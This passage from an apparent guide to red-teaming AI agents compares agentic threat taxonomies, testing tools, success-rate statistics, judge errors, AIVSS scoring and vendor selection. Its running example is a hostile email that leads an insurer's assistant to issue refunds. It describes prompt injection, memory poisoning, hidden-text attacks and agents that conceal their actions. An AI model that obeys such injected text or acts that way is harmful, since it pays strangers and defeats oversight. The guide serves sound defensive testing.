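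| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, applications and other agents | Customers, incoming email and the refund tool |

People who think of an agent as a model with a chat window can use the layers to identify its other parts and the connections between them. For example, a false policy page starts in layer 2, reaches the customer in layer 7, and may leave no trace in layer 5 if nobody logs which passages the model read.

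Layer 6 is less useful than its name suggests. Huang assumes that companies also use AI agents as security tools, and layer 6 lists only threats to those agents. An insurer with ordinary access controls would find little to test there. Layer 7 contains most of the threats that involve tools and goals, as well as false reviews in agent marketplaces, so testers will probably spend far longer on it than on the other layers.

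Anyone who cites MAESTRO now needs to give a version, because "layer 6" may refer to different things in old and new reports. The Cloud Security Alliance's (CSA's) *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June 2026, has ten layers. They follow the reference architecture in the CSA's *AI Agents* (2026), which puts infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge in layers 1 to 3, the agent's actions and environment in layers 4 to 7, and governance and accountability in layers 8 to 10.

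Many companies have no threat model of either kind. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes security teams that have no threat models for agents their developers have already deployed with access to databases and email.

### OWASP's Top 10 for agents

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is the other common supplement, and OWASP describes it as a starting point. Each entry number has the prefix ASI, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. The entries match the CSA's twelve categories only loosely.

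| OWASP entry | Closest CSA categories |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Goal and instruction manipulation |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | Authorization and control hijacking; critical system interaction |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Authorization and control hijacking |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Supply chain and dependency attacks |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | None of its own; parts of critical system interaction |
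| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Memory and context manipulation; knowledge base poisoning |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Multi-agent exploitation |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Impact chain and blast radius; hallucination exploitation |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Checker-out-of-the-loop, in part |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | None of its own; parts of multi-agent exploitation |

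Two CSA categories, resource exhaustion and untraceability, have no entry in OWASP's list. Both matter to the insurer, which has to pay the cloud bill and explain its refunds to auditors. A team whose agent writes and runs code shouldn't rely on the CSA guide alone, because the guide mentions code execution only in passing. OWASP lists it as a separate risk, ASI05. The CSA's tests also focus on attackers and mostly leave out agents that conceal what they are doing or act on their own initiative, which OWASP includes in ASI10.

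Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) present the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as a response to real events and insist that the risks are not theoretical. Their announcement names an incident for six of the ten entries but none for privilege abuse, inter-agent communication, cascading failures or misplaced human trust, so the evidence behind the list looks uneven.

### The CSA's evaluation of PyRIT

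Running dozens of tests by hand is slow. In June 2026 the CSA and the OWASP AI Exchange reported on how far PyRIT, Microsoft's free Python Risk Identification Toolkit, could automate them. A tester gives PyRIT a set of hostile prompts and a goal. PyRIT sends the prompts to a model, scores the replies and saves everything. It can also adapt each new message to the model's last reply. The evaluators connected it to GPT-4 and to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud.

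The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT works well for testing a model's text output. Its main limitation is that it doesn't natively run agents or call tools, so any role, memory or permission in a test is simulated in the text of the conversation. For example, a PyRIT prompt can state that the model is now an administrator, and PyRIT can record whether the response accepts this, but no actual permission changes. Its memory-poisoning prompts similarly assert a false memory in the chat, so they don't test whether a note planted in an agent's storage still affects the agent a week later.

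For the refund tool, PyRIT could send a hundred requests for money that isn't owed and count how often the agent agrees to pay. It couldn't check whether the dummy ledger had changed. Testers would have to connect its results to the tool log themselves, which the CSA acknowledges takes extra work. Tests with several agents are outside its present scope.

The evaluation also puts PyRIT's coverage at over 95% for core red-teaming work, 80% for prompt-level tests of agents, 40% for checks on the behaviour of the whole system, and 30% for built-in reporting. These figures are best read as informed impressions, because the CSA doesn't explain how it calculated them and gives reporting the lowest score while counting it as part of the core work, which has the highest.

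An appendix shows a model refusing 18 of 20 memory-poisoning prompts and 19 of 20 tool-misuse prompts. These are probably sample figures, because they appear under a heading about expected output, in a plan whose next step is to carry out the tests. Nobody should quote them as a measure of how safe a model is.

The CSA's 2025 guide is fairly frank about the drawbacks of Microsoft's PyRIT, even though it honours Microsoft as one of five "Premier AI Safety Ambassadors". It describes PyRIT as hard for beginners and says that an expert must choose the strategy and interpret the results. The expert may also have trouble finding a model to write the attacks, since many refuse.

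Other tools also run the agent's actions. Huang's guide lists AgentDojo, a research test environment with simulated email and banking, where agents call tools and change the state of accounts. It has 97 tasks and 629 security tests, and it measures both whether an attack succeeds and whether the agent still does its legitimate work. AgentDojo is closer to what the insurer needs, but the insurer's testers would still have to build their own refund tool in it.

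### Microsoft's revised list of agent failures

Microsoft's internal red team keeps its own list of failure modes in AI agents, which can be used to check the CSA's categories. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announced the first version, based largely on interviews and threat modelling, a month before the CSA guide. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after twelve months of tests on deployed agents.

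The CSA guide had already covered two of the seven well. Goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects an agent's aim without fully taking it over, corresponds to Huang's tests of gradual goal changes. Inter-agent trust escalation, in which an agent claims a false identity or more rights than it has, is close to the confused deputy and impersonation tests.

Four more are only partly in the guide:

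- Agentic supply chain compromise: Microsoft stresses that a plugin can do harm through a description in plain English, with no malicious code. Huang cites an example of this, but most of the guide's supply-chain steps look for altered software.
- MCP and plugin abuse: the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Huang has a test for one MCP server interfering with another, but no full set of tests for the protocol. Researchers published 99 known vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025, according to Microsoft.
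- Session context contamination: an attacker introduces material early in a session that biases later decisions. The guide tests false memories and gradual changes of goal, but doesn't treat an ordinary long session as a risk in itself.
- Capability disclosure: an agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules. Huang tests whether it reveals its goals, which is narrower.

The CSA guide has no test for the seventh category, attacks on agents that use a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking. Attackers can put instructions in text too small for a person to read, or in an image that the agent has to interpret. The omission is understandable for a guide from May 2025, but it is serious for anyone testing such an agent today.

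Microsoft's findings can also help a team decide where to spend time. Hostile text in outside content was the most reliable way in, and the testers exploited failures of human approval more consistently than any other weakness. In several engagements, an attack went from an outside message to stolen data or a similar outcome with no human involvement after the agent started. The insurer's assistant is exposed to this kind of attack because it starts work whenever an email arrives.

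The announcement gives few details to support these rankings. Microsoft reports "very high frequency" without saying how many engagements it ran or what kinds of agent it tested. It also reports that experience disproved some of its 2025 predictions, but doesn't identify them. Naming them would have helped teams decide which tests to drop. The lists also aren't fully independent, so they may agree partly because some of the same people contributed to both. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name two leaders of Microsoft's red team among the reviewers of OWASP's Top 10, and note that Microsoft's taxonomy cites earlier OWASP work.

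Capability disclosure is probably the easiest of the missing tests to add. Microsoft found that many of its most damaging attacks depended on details of the system, which testers could often get by asking for them. The insurer's testers already plan to find out by email what the assistant can do. They can ask the same question in the chat window, as a customer and in each supported language, and compare the answers with the assistant's actual list of tools.

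## Scoring, reporting and retesting

Suppose the insurer's testers send one hostile email to the test copy 200 times, resetting the copy each time. The assistant ignores the email 190 times and orders a refund ten times. The testers have to decide whether this counts as a finding, how serious it is, and what result would convince them that a fix worked.

### How many tries are enough

In its January 2025 guide, OWASP tells testers to try each adversarial prompt several times. For example, after 15 attempts, they should flag the prompt as potentially vulnerable if it has triggered a harmful response. For prompt injection, a single success may be enough, although testers should check whether they can reproduce it. A single success is the right standard for the refund tool because a thief needs only one email to work.

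OWASP doesn't explain why it chose 15, and the number is too low to find rare failures reliably. If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an attack that works 5% of the time, the chance in 15 tries is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. A team that stopped at 15 would miss the insurer's refund email almost half the time.

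Fifteen failures in a row therefore prove little. If the true rate were above 18%, so long a run of failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so 18% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. The bound falls slowly as testers add tries:

| Tries without a success | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For longer runs, dividing three by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer. Software can send 299 emails in an afternoon, but the insurer's rules limit daily requests to the model. Testers should therefore save long runs for goals where one success would do real harm, while fifteen tries may be plenty when the goal is to get a rude reply.

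The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another. Testers come close to this when they send the same email to a freshly reset copy of the application each time. Real attackers read each reply and change their wording, so their chances can improve with every attempt. The bound also covers only the email the testers sent, so 299 failures can show that this email rarely works, but not that prompt injection rarely works. If the application reuses stored replies, 299 tries may provide no more evidence than one.

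OWASP points out that it can be hard to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake when a model is right only 90-odd percent of the time. Testers can compare hostile requests with polite ones for refunds that nobody is owed. If the insurer's assistant also pays 4% of the polite requests, the hostile wording has added little, and the developers should look first at how the assistant decides who is owed money.

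### What each metric measures

The metrics appendix of the 2025 guide has two measures of attacks, attack success rate and detection rate. According to NeuralTrust, the draft of OWASP's Manual used attack success rate, recall, false-positive rate and pass@k. These statistics all have standard definitions.

| Metric | Definition | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The share of attack attempts that achieve the tester's goal | 10 refunds from 200 emails: 5% |
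| Recall | The share of real attacks that a detector catches, which the 2025 guide calls the detection rate | The mail filter flags 150 of 200 different hostile emails: 75% |
| False-positive rate | The share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags | The filter flags 20 of 1,000 ordinary emails: 2% |
| pass@k | The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds | About 54% for the refund email when k is 15 |

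Recall means little without the false-positive rate, because a filter that blocked every email would have perfect recall. Even together, the two measures can mislead, because the 50 hostile emails that got past the filter may include the only ones that would have fooled the assistant. The name pass@k comes from tests of models that write code, where a pass is a good result, but in red teaming it means that an attacker got through.

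Other measures in the appendix suit the insurer's objective on language and dialect. Statistical parity difference is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, and disparate impact is the ratio of those rates. If the assistant grants 80% of valid refund requests in standard English and 72% of the same requests in a dialect, the difference is eight percentage points and the ratio is 0.9. The appendix also suggests counting tests completed and tokens (units of text) processed. These counts measure activity, which a manager could easily mistake for progress. OWASP left guidance on thresholds for a later version.

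### When two success rates can be compared

The insurer may want to compare two models, or this year's result with last year's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for such comparisons. The success rates have to describe the same kind of success, and each has to be a valid measurement of it.

Published research often fails the first condition. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack scored 89% and an established one scored 31%. But the new attack had 392 tries at each harmful request and needed only one success, while the established attack had one try. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model. With 50 tries at each request and a setting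 that made the model's answers more varied, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on that model, though with a somewhat different method of judging success.

A single average can also hide what needs fixing. Suppose every email in one set of 20 hostile emails works 5% of the time, while in a second set of 20, one email always works and the rest never do. Both sets have a 5% success rate on a single try, but after 15 tries of each email, about 54% of the first set will have worked at least once, compared with 5% of the second. The insurer could block the one reliable email in the second set with a narrow fix, but the first set suggests a general weakness. Testers should report the rate for each attack and state whether they are counting attempts, prompts or goals.

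Scores also depend on the choice of test prompts. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about using adult dating apps successfully, although no supplier's policy, reasonably read, would forbid answering it. If the insurer's test set counted any answer about arson as a failure, a helpful assistant would look dangerous.

### Errors by automated judges

The tool log shows whether a refund attack worked. Many teams use a second language model to judge written answers, which can number in the thousands.

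Suppose the judge catches 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers. It reads 1,000 answers and flags 100, an apparent failure rate of 10%. The true rate is about 5.9%. Of roughly 59 real failures, the judge caught 53 and missed six, and the other 47 flags were false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the general correction, which statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

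true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity, here 95%, is the share of acceptable answers that the judge correctly does not flag. The calculation is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.05 ÷ 0.85.

As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, a judge's sensitivity and specificity aren't known in advance, so people have to label a calibration set of answers and check how often the judge agrees. Estimates from a small set are imprecise. If the judge wrongly flags five of 100 acceptable answers, its real false-positive rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, which would put the corrected failure rate between zero and about 9%. The insurer would need several hundred labelled answers to rely much on the 5.9%.

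A judge that does well on ordinary answers may do badly on the output of attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels, covering five attack methods and four models. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already called harmful, and they agreed with it in 1,437 cases, about 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). This selection made the task unusually hard, so the results don't mean that judges are useless on everyday text. The results also give little information about how many harmful answers judges miss.

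Repeated tries make a false alarm more likely. With a false-positive rate of 5% and independent errors, a judge would flag at least one of 15 answers from a perfectly safe assistant 54% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 variations of a request, benefited disproportionately from judges' false alarms. The paper's proposed remedies include multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) and collecting several flagged answers for each harmful request before counting it as a success.

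The judge may also treat two models differently. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. The insurer could see the same kind of false difference after its supplier updates the model, only because the new version phrases its refusals differently. People should therefore read every flagged answer that could lead to a serious finding, and a random sample of the answers the judge passed. They should also watch for hostile text aimed at the judge, because the judge reads the attacker's words along with the assistant's reply.

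### Why a success rate is not a severity rating

Severity depends on the success rate, the harm from each success, how often people will try, and whether anyone would notice in time. A jailbreak that makes the assistant tell a rude joke 60% of the time matters less to the insurer than an email that gets a refund 5% of the time. A thief who sent 1,000 such emails could expect 50 refunds, worth $7,500 at $150 each.

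OWASP's 2025 guide suggests four severity levels. Critical findings need immediate attention, high ones a rapid response, and medium ones a planned fix, while low ones go on a list for later. Each business can define the levels for itself. This is enough for one company's report, but two testing firms might rate the same flaw differently.

### Scoring the refund attack with AIVSS

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is an attempt at a common scale. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual way to rate software flaws. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a study of four rating systems, describes how CVSS turns a fixed set of answers into a score from 0 to 10. The assessor records how an attacker reaches the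 system, how complex the attack is, whether a user has to do something, and how far the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The refund email scores 6.9 in CVSS version 4.0, at the top of the medium band. It gets this score because the attacker can send it over the internet without an account, the assistant opens it without anyone's help, and it does limited damage to the integrity of the insurer's payments. If the attacker had to log in first, the score would be 5.3.

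OWASP then adds an uplift to the score, based on what the agent can do. The assessor scores ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. The insurer's assistant might receive the following scores.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | It issues refunds without human approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can change things, but only through a few limited tools |
| Natural language | 1 | Text in a message can directly set off a refund |
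| Context | 0.5 | It acts on a narrow set of information about the customer |
| Unpredictability | 0.5 | Its decisions vary, but the payment system caps each refund |
| Opacity | 0.5 | The logs show its actions but not all of its reasons |
| Memory | 0.5 | It remembers the current conversation only |
| Changing identity | 0 | It always uses the same account |
| Other agents | 0 | It works alone |
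| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its own instructions or tools |

The total is 4.5. The calculation has two steps:

- uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 for a flaw that attackers already exploit, 0.97 when a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 when the flaw is only theoretical. The testers have a demonstration, so the uplift is 3.1 × 0.45 × 0.97, or about 1.35. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. OWASP's default is 1.00, which seems right here because the $200 cap doesn't stop repeated refunds. The final score is 8.3, in the high band (7.0 to 8.9).

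If the testers had counted the cap as a partial defence, the score would have been 6.9, or medium. The report should therefore include the reasons for every input as well as the result.

It also needs the AIVSS version number. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, used AIVSS 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the agent score instead of adding an uplift. With the same ten answers, the older formula would give the refund attack 5.5. A company that switched versions between two reports could wrongly think its assistant had become much more dangerous.

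### Are such scores worth having?

Critics object that a formula like this makes rough opinions look like measurements. The ten factors count equally, though nobody has shown that memory adds as much risk as autonomy. OWASP itself cautions that AIVSS scores indicate only order, so the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 9 to 10, and averaging scores is meaningless. Yet the formula adds and multiplies its inputs as if the differences between their values were meaningful. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes another scoring method for AI risk, cites researchers who see CVSS as only a proxy for an organisation's risk and others who find it a poor fit for systems whose weaknesses change over time.

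OWASP's own examples also suggest that AIVSS may not separate serious flaws from lesser ones very well. The ten worked examples start from CVSS scores between 2.1 and 9.4, but seven end up critical and the other three high. Half a point on any one factor would have lifted the refund attack from medium to high. The formula doesn't include the attack success rate or the amount of money at risk, so an email that worked 90% of the time could get the same 8.3.

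One argument for such scores is that people will rank findings anyway, and a written formula at least lets others see where they disagree. OWASP advises readers to use the severity bands and ignore small decimal differences. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends limiting the agent's freedom, tools or memory, because patching the original flaw won't reduce the risk much. The project is also developing decision trees that use the scores to help decide what to fix.

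AIVSS is useful for a first ranking of findings if the insurer puts the success rate and the possible loss beside each score. It is less useful after a fix. OWASP has provisionally set the minimum mitigation factor at 0.67, on the view that no defence fully removes the risk of an unpredictable agent. The attack would therefore still score 5.5 even if the payment system rejected every refund that wasn't owed. The insurer would do better to retest and close the finding than to rescore it.

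### What goes into the report

Reporting is the seventh phase of the Manual, and OWASP stresses reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. According to NeuralTrust's account of the draft, results should also remain valid across model updates and make sense to executives, engineers and compliance staff. Executives at the insurer need to know that strangers can take money, while engineers need the exact text that reached the model.

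OWASP's 2025 guide says every finding should include the test case, the evidence, an assessment of the impact and specific recommendations. The refund finding could look like this.

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | A stranger can obtain a refund by email on a policy that is owed nothing |
| Result | 10 successes in 200 tries: 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9% |
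| Conditions | Model version, standing instructions, filters, tool permissions, test dates, and a fresh copy for each try |
| Evidence | The email, the full text that reached the model, the tool log and the dummy ledger, for failed tries as well as successful ones |
| Severity | High: AIVSS 0.8 score of 8.3, with reasons; expected loss of $7,500 per 1,000 emails at $150 each |
| OWASP identifiers | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack, ASI02 Tool Misuse, AITG-APP-02 indirect prompt injection |
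| ATLAS identifiers (July 2026 release) | AML.T0051.001 indirect prompt injection, AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Recommendation | Have the payment system check that a refund is owed before it pays |
| Owner and deadline | The head of payments, with a date for the retest |

The identifiers let the insurer group similar findings from different testers and look up known defences. They don't make a finding more credible, so testers shouldn't pad the list with loosely related entries.

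Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct a flawed success rate afterwards unless they logged the experiment in great detail. If the insurer keeps every raw answer, it can later rescore the old results with a better judge. But the hostile email is a working attack, so only the people who need it should have access. The rules on deleting transcripts should make an exception for attacks that the insurer wants to reuse.

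OWASP's list of activities continues after the report. The testers review the report with the insurer's staff and correct any mistakes, then the people responsible for risk decide what to do about each finding. It makes sense to correct the report first because developers may know that a supposed leak contained only invented data, or that a "minor" flaw also exists in a more important system. A separate review covers how the testing went.

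### Detection rules and regression tests

In the Manual's final phase, remediation, NeuralTrust describes turning every confirmed attack into a "defensive detection artifact", such as a rule that alerts staff when someone tries the attack again, and a regression test. The test repeats the attack automatically whenever developers change the system, to check that the flaw hasn't come back.

A detection rule needs a very low false-positive rate because real attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 is hostile, and a rule catches 90% of hostile emails but wrongly flags 1% of the others. For every 10,000 emails, staff would get about 100 false alarms and, on average, less than one real alert, so they would soon stop checking. A rule based on the assistant's actions would probably work better than one based on an email's wording. The insurer could raise an alert whenever the assistant orders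 a refund while handling an email from an address that doesn't match the policyholder's. Testers should then repeat the attack and confirm that the alert reaches someone.

Regression tests of a language model need repetition. If developers accidentally restore the flaw behind the refund email, a single run will miss it 95% of the time. The insurer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. It could run a few attempts after each small change and the full set before a release. Testing a check in the payment system takes only a few runs. The test set should also include valid requests, in case a fix blocks refunds that customers are owed.

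### Retesting after a fix or a model update

A retest should begin with the original attack, under the same conditions and with the same number of tries. After the developers add a warning to the assistant's instructions, successes might fall from ten in 200 to four in 200, but a drop at least that large would happen about 9% of the time even if the warning had no effect. Even if all 200 tries failed, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or 15 refunds for every 1,000 emails.

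Testers should then try to get around the fix, because a fix that stops only the original wording hasn't closed the finding. They can reword the email, translate it, or put the same request in an attachment or a policy page. If the developers moved the check into the payment system, testers should also send it bad orders directly from the assistant's account.

The insurer rents its model, so the assistant's behaviour can change even when its own developers change nothing. OWASP recommends a new AIVSS assessment after a significant change to the system, including a new model, tool, memory store or outside connection. It also recommends one after new kinds of attack appear and at regular risk reviews. The insurer should ask its supplier for notice of model updates and, if possible, keep using the old version until it has run the regression tests on the new one.

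Those tests contain only attacks that someone has already found. A new model may resist all of them and still be manipulated by an email that its predecessor would have ignored, so a major update also needs a few days of testing with new attacks. To compare the two versions' success rates, the insurer should use the same judge for both or have people label a sample of answers from each.

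## Choosing tools and outside testers

The insurer probably doesn't employ anyone who can spend three weeks attacking an AI agent, so it will have to hire a firm, buy software or both. Bidders are hard to tell apart because a firm with years of experience testing payment agents and one that runs a downloaded list of jailbreaks can both advertise "AI red teaming". OWASP's Vendor Evaluation Criteria, version 1.0, is meant to help buyers distinguish real testing from what OWASP calls "jailbreak-only" offerings.

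### What to expect from a vendor

OWASP divides the systems a vendor might test into simple ones (chatbots and document assistants) and advanced ones (agents that call tools, systems built on the Model Context Protocol and groups of cooperating agents).

Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes what OWASP expects of vendors that test simple and advanced systems. On a simple system, a vendor should be able to hold long hostile conversations, pose as different people, attack the document search and repeat its attempts, since a model may behave differently in each session. On an advanced system, the vendor also has to tamper with tool inputs, plant false memories, try to get an ordinary user's agent to call an administrator's tool, and track effects across sessions.

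The insurer's assistant looks simple because customers see a chat window, but the refund tool makes it advanced. A bidder who priced it as a chatbot would leave out the refund tool. The German testing firm usd AG objects to the division between simple and advanced systems for this reason. Its *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026) points out that a supposedly simple chatbot can process sensitive data, connect to internal systems or trigger actions. The insurer can avoid the problem by sending every bidder its one-page scope, which names the mailbox, the policy folder and the refund tool.

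Strong vendors can reproduce their multi-message attacks, write tests for the customer's own system that find new problems, and explain how technical failures harm the business. Weak ones present a stock set of jailbreaks as original work, promise one-click testing or complete coverage, or look only at what the model writes, and so would not check the insurer's dummy ledger.

OWASP also wants measurements that buyers can check. For chatbots, these include how often jailbreaks succeed, how often attacks get past the guardrails, how often the model makes things up and how serious the leaks are. For document assistants, vendors should measure how reliably the search works under attack. For agents, they should report how often tools misfire and how often the agent makes unsafe tool calls. At the insurer, the unsafe-call rate could be the share of hostile emails that lead the assistant to order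 a refund the rules don't allow. OWASP warns buyers about scores that vendors give without explaining how they calculated severity or how others could reproduce the result.

To make results reproducible, vendors should keep logs that allow an exact replay of a multi-step attack. The insurer should expect a replay to give roughly the same success rate, not identical replies. OWASP treats human verification of severe findings as a core expectation. Buyers should get specific answers about how long the vendor keeps data, who can see it, how the vendor isolates sensitive prompts, and whether outside model suppliers receive any of the data.

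usd AG has two more complaints: that OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence, and that it neglects the websites, servers and permissions around the AI. The firm sells penetration tests by human experts, so it would gain if buyers agreed. But its second complaint fits OWASP's own advice elsewhere to combine AI tests with conventional ones. usd AG also notes that German-speaking buyers would usually call the services in OWASP's criteria penetration tests, so the insurer should compare what bidders propose to do and ignore what they call it.

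### Eight questions for a bidder

The insurer could turn the criteria into the following questions. The answers are invented.

| Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Where would you attack our assistant first? | The mailbox, because strangers can write to it and the assistant can pay refunds | The chat window, with our standard jailbreaks |
| 2. How will you know whether a refund attack worked? | We compare the tool log and the ledger before and after each attempt | We read the assistant's reply |
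| 3. How do you test effects that outlast one conversation? | We plant text in one session or document and look for its effects later, from another account | Each of our tests is a single message |
| 4. What have you found for a client that a standard attack set would have missed? | An anonymised finding, with the reasoning that led to it | We have 50,000 prompts in our library |
| 5. What will you measure, and how do you rate severity? | The success rate for each goal, the number of attempts and a written reason for each rating | A security score out of 100, from our own formula |
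| 6. Can our developers replay a successful attack? | Yes, from a log of every input, tool call and setting, with the success rate to expect | You'll get screenshots, because AI is unpredictable |
| 7. Who checks a severe finding before we see it? | A named tester repeats the attack and reads the evidence | Our AI judge is very accurate |
| 8. Who will receive our prompts, documents and results? | A list of companies, including model suppliers, with access rules and deletion dates | Don't worry, we encrypt everything |

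A good salesperson can rehearse most of these answers, so the insurer should also ask for a redacted report from an earlier engagement and check whether it gives success rates and records failed attempts. The insurer will also need quotes for the same scope, because few vendors publish prices. Of the six commercial platforms in Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), only one published its prices, which ran from a free plan to $1,499 a month, with larger contracts priced individually.

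### What the common tools do

Many testers use free software for part of the work, and a bidder's choice of tool affects what they are likely to find. Four well-known open-source tools had new releases between September and November 2026.

| Tool | Maker | What it does | What the insurer's testers would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Scans a model with ready-made attacks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and leaks | Attacks that involve refunds and policies |
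| PyRIT | Microsoft | Lets testers script attacks, including long conversations in which one model attacks another | A link to the tool log, since it doesn't run agents itself |
| Promptfoo | Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI | Writes attacks from a description of the application, sends them and grades the replies | The insurer's own rules, and a way to send attacks by email |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Provides a framework for building evaluations of models and agents | The test prompts and most of the code |

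Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 23 red-teaming resources. Eighteen could run tests against a model directly, while the other five only helped testers, for instance by generating prompts. CSET places the tools on a range from benchmarks, such as garak, to harnesses, such as Inspect. A benchmark runs a fixed set of prompts and is quick to use, but it can't follow up on a surprising reply and doesn't cover new attacks until a developer updates it. A harness lets testers build almost any evaluation if they can write the code and supply the data.

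Developers design each type of tool with particular attackers and harms in mind. CSET's example is a tool that tricks an office assistant into emailing out confidential data. That tool would help little in testing whether the assistant might destroy something with no attacker involved. OWASP similarly cautions that each tool on the AI Exchange's list addresses only some of the threats.

More than half of the 18 testing tools used an AI model to score replies. CSET found none with built-in support for human scoring, and no discussion in their documentation of how reliable the AI scores were. OWASP's criteria treat human scoring support as essential for severe findings, so the insurer will have to budget for people to read the answers behind those findings and for a spreadsheet or similar record of their verdicts. AI judges make enough errors on attack output that skipping this step would be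 unwise.

CSET also compared what the tools report. A summary figure such as an attack success rate makes two runs easy to compare, but testers can't check it without the log of prompts and replies. A log from a long automated run may be too large to read in full. The insurer needs both, so it can start with the figure and then read the log for the attacks that worked.

Promptfoo shows how much work it takes to fit a tool to one application. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* describes three main parts of a test. A plugin generates attacks of one kind, such as attempts to get at another customer's data. A strategy changes how an attack arrives, such as by translating it into code or spreading it over several messages. A grader decides whether the attack succeeded. Testers can also write their own rule and have the software generate attacks on it. One of Promptfoo's examples forbids refunds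 outside the return window without a manager's exception code, which is close to what the insurer needs.

By default, these attacks go to the target as ordinary prompts. To test the mailbox, the insurer's testers would have to write a short script that puts each attack into an email, waits for the assistant to process it, and returns the reply and any new entry in the dummy ledger. The grader could then see whether money had moved.

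The data question that the insurer would ask a bidder also applies to the software. Unless testers change the settings, an OpenAI model or Promptfoo's remote service writes the attacks and grades the replies, so another company can receive a description of the assistant and whatever it reveals under attack. Testers can generate the attacks on their own computers, but Promptfoo warns that the quality is then generally low. It also warns that some model suppliers, such as Anthropic, may disable an account that generates harmful test cases.

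### What a coverage claim means

Sellers often advertise "OWASP coverage" or "ATLAS coverage", which usually means that someone has matched their tests to the headings of a list. The phrase doesn't show how many attacks are under each heading, how good they are or what happened when the seller ran them.

Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* page documents in unusual detail how the tool's checks match the framework. Its ATLAS preset, a ready-made selection of plugins, has checks for 15 of the 16 tactics. The page marks AI Model Access as a gap, but further down it offers a test against "all MITRE ATLAS tactics". Checks are matched to tactics rather than techniques, so a tactic that includes many different attacks can count as covered with a single check.

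Some checks don't test what their heading suggests. In ATLAS, Resource Development is the stage where attackers obtain what they need for an attack. Promptfoo tests this tactic by asking the model for help with cybercrime, illegal drugs and weapons. If the insurer's assistant refused every request, it would get a good result, but the insurer would learn nothing about whether an attacker could prepare a hostile email.

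The preset in Promptfoo's *OWASP LLM Top 10* has a similar weakness. For data and model poisoning, it checks for possible effects, such as harmful or invented answers, and would probably miss the contractor's false $0 deductible. Promptfoo has a separate utility that creates poisoned documents, but testers have to load them into the document store themselves. A buyer who saw only a tick beside "poisoning" couldn't tell which of the two tests the seller had run.

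The number of tests also matters. A seller could mark a category as tested after the model refuses a single hostile prompt, but one try is very likely to miss an attack that works only occasionally. Promptfoo generates five tests for each plugin by default. If each had a 5% chance of success, all five would still fail 77% of the time. Promptfoo's strategies add variations, which make finding a successful attack more likely, and testers can raise the number of tests for the plugins that matter most to them.

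Promptfoo assigns a default severity to each plugin, so a "critical" label in its report reflects the kind of test, not the insurer's likely loss. Testers can change the default severity before they run the scan.

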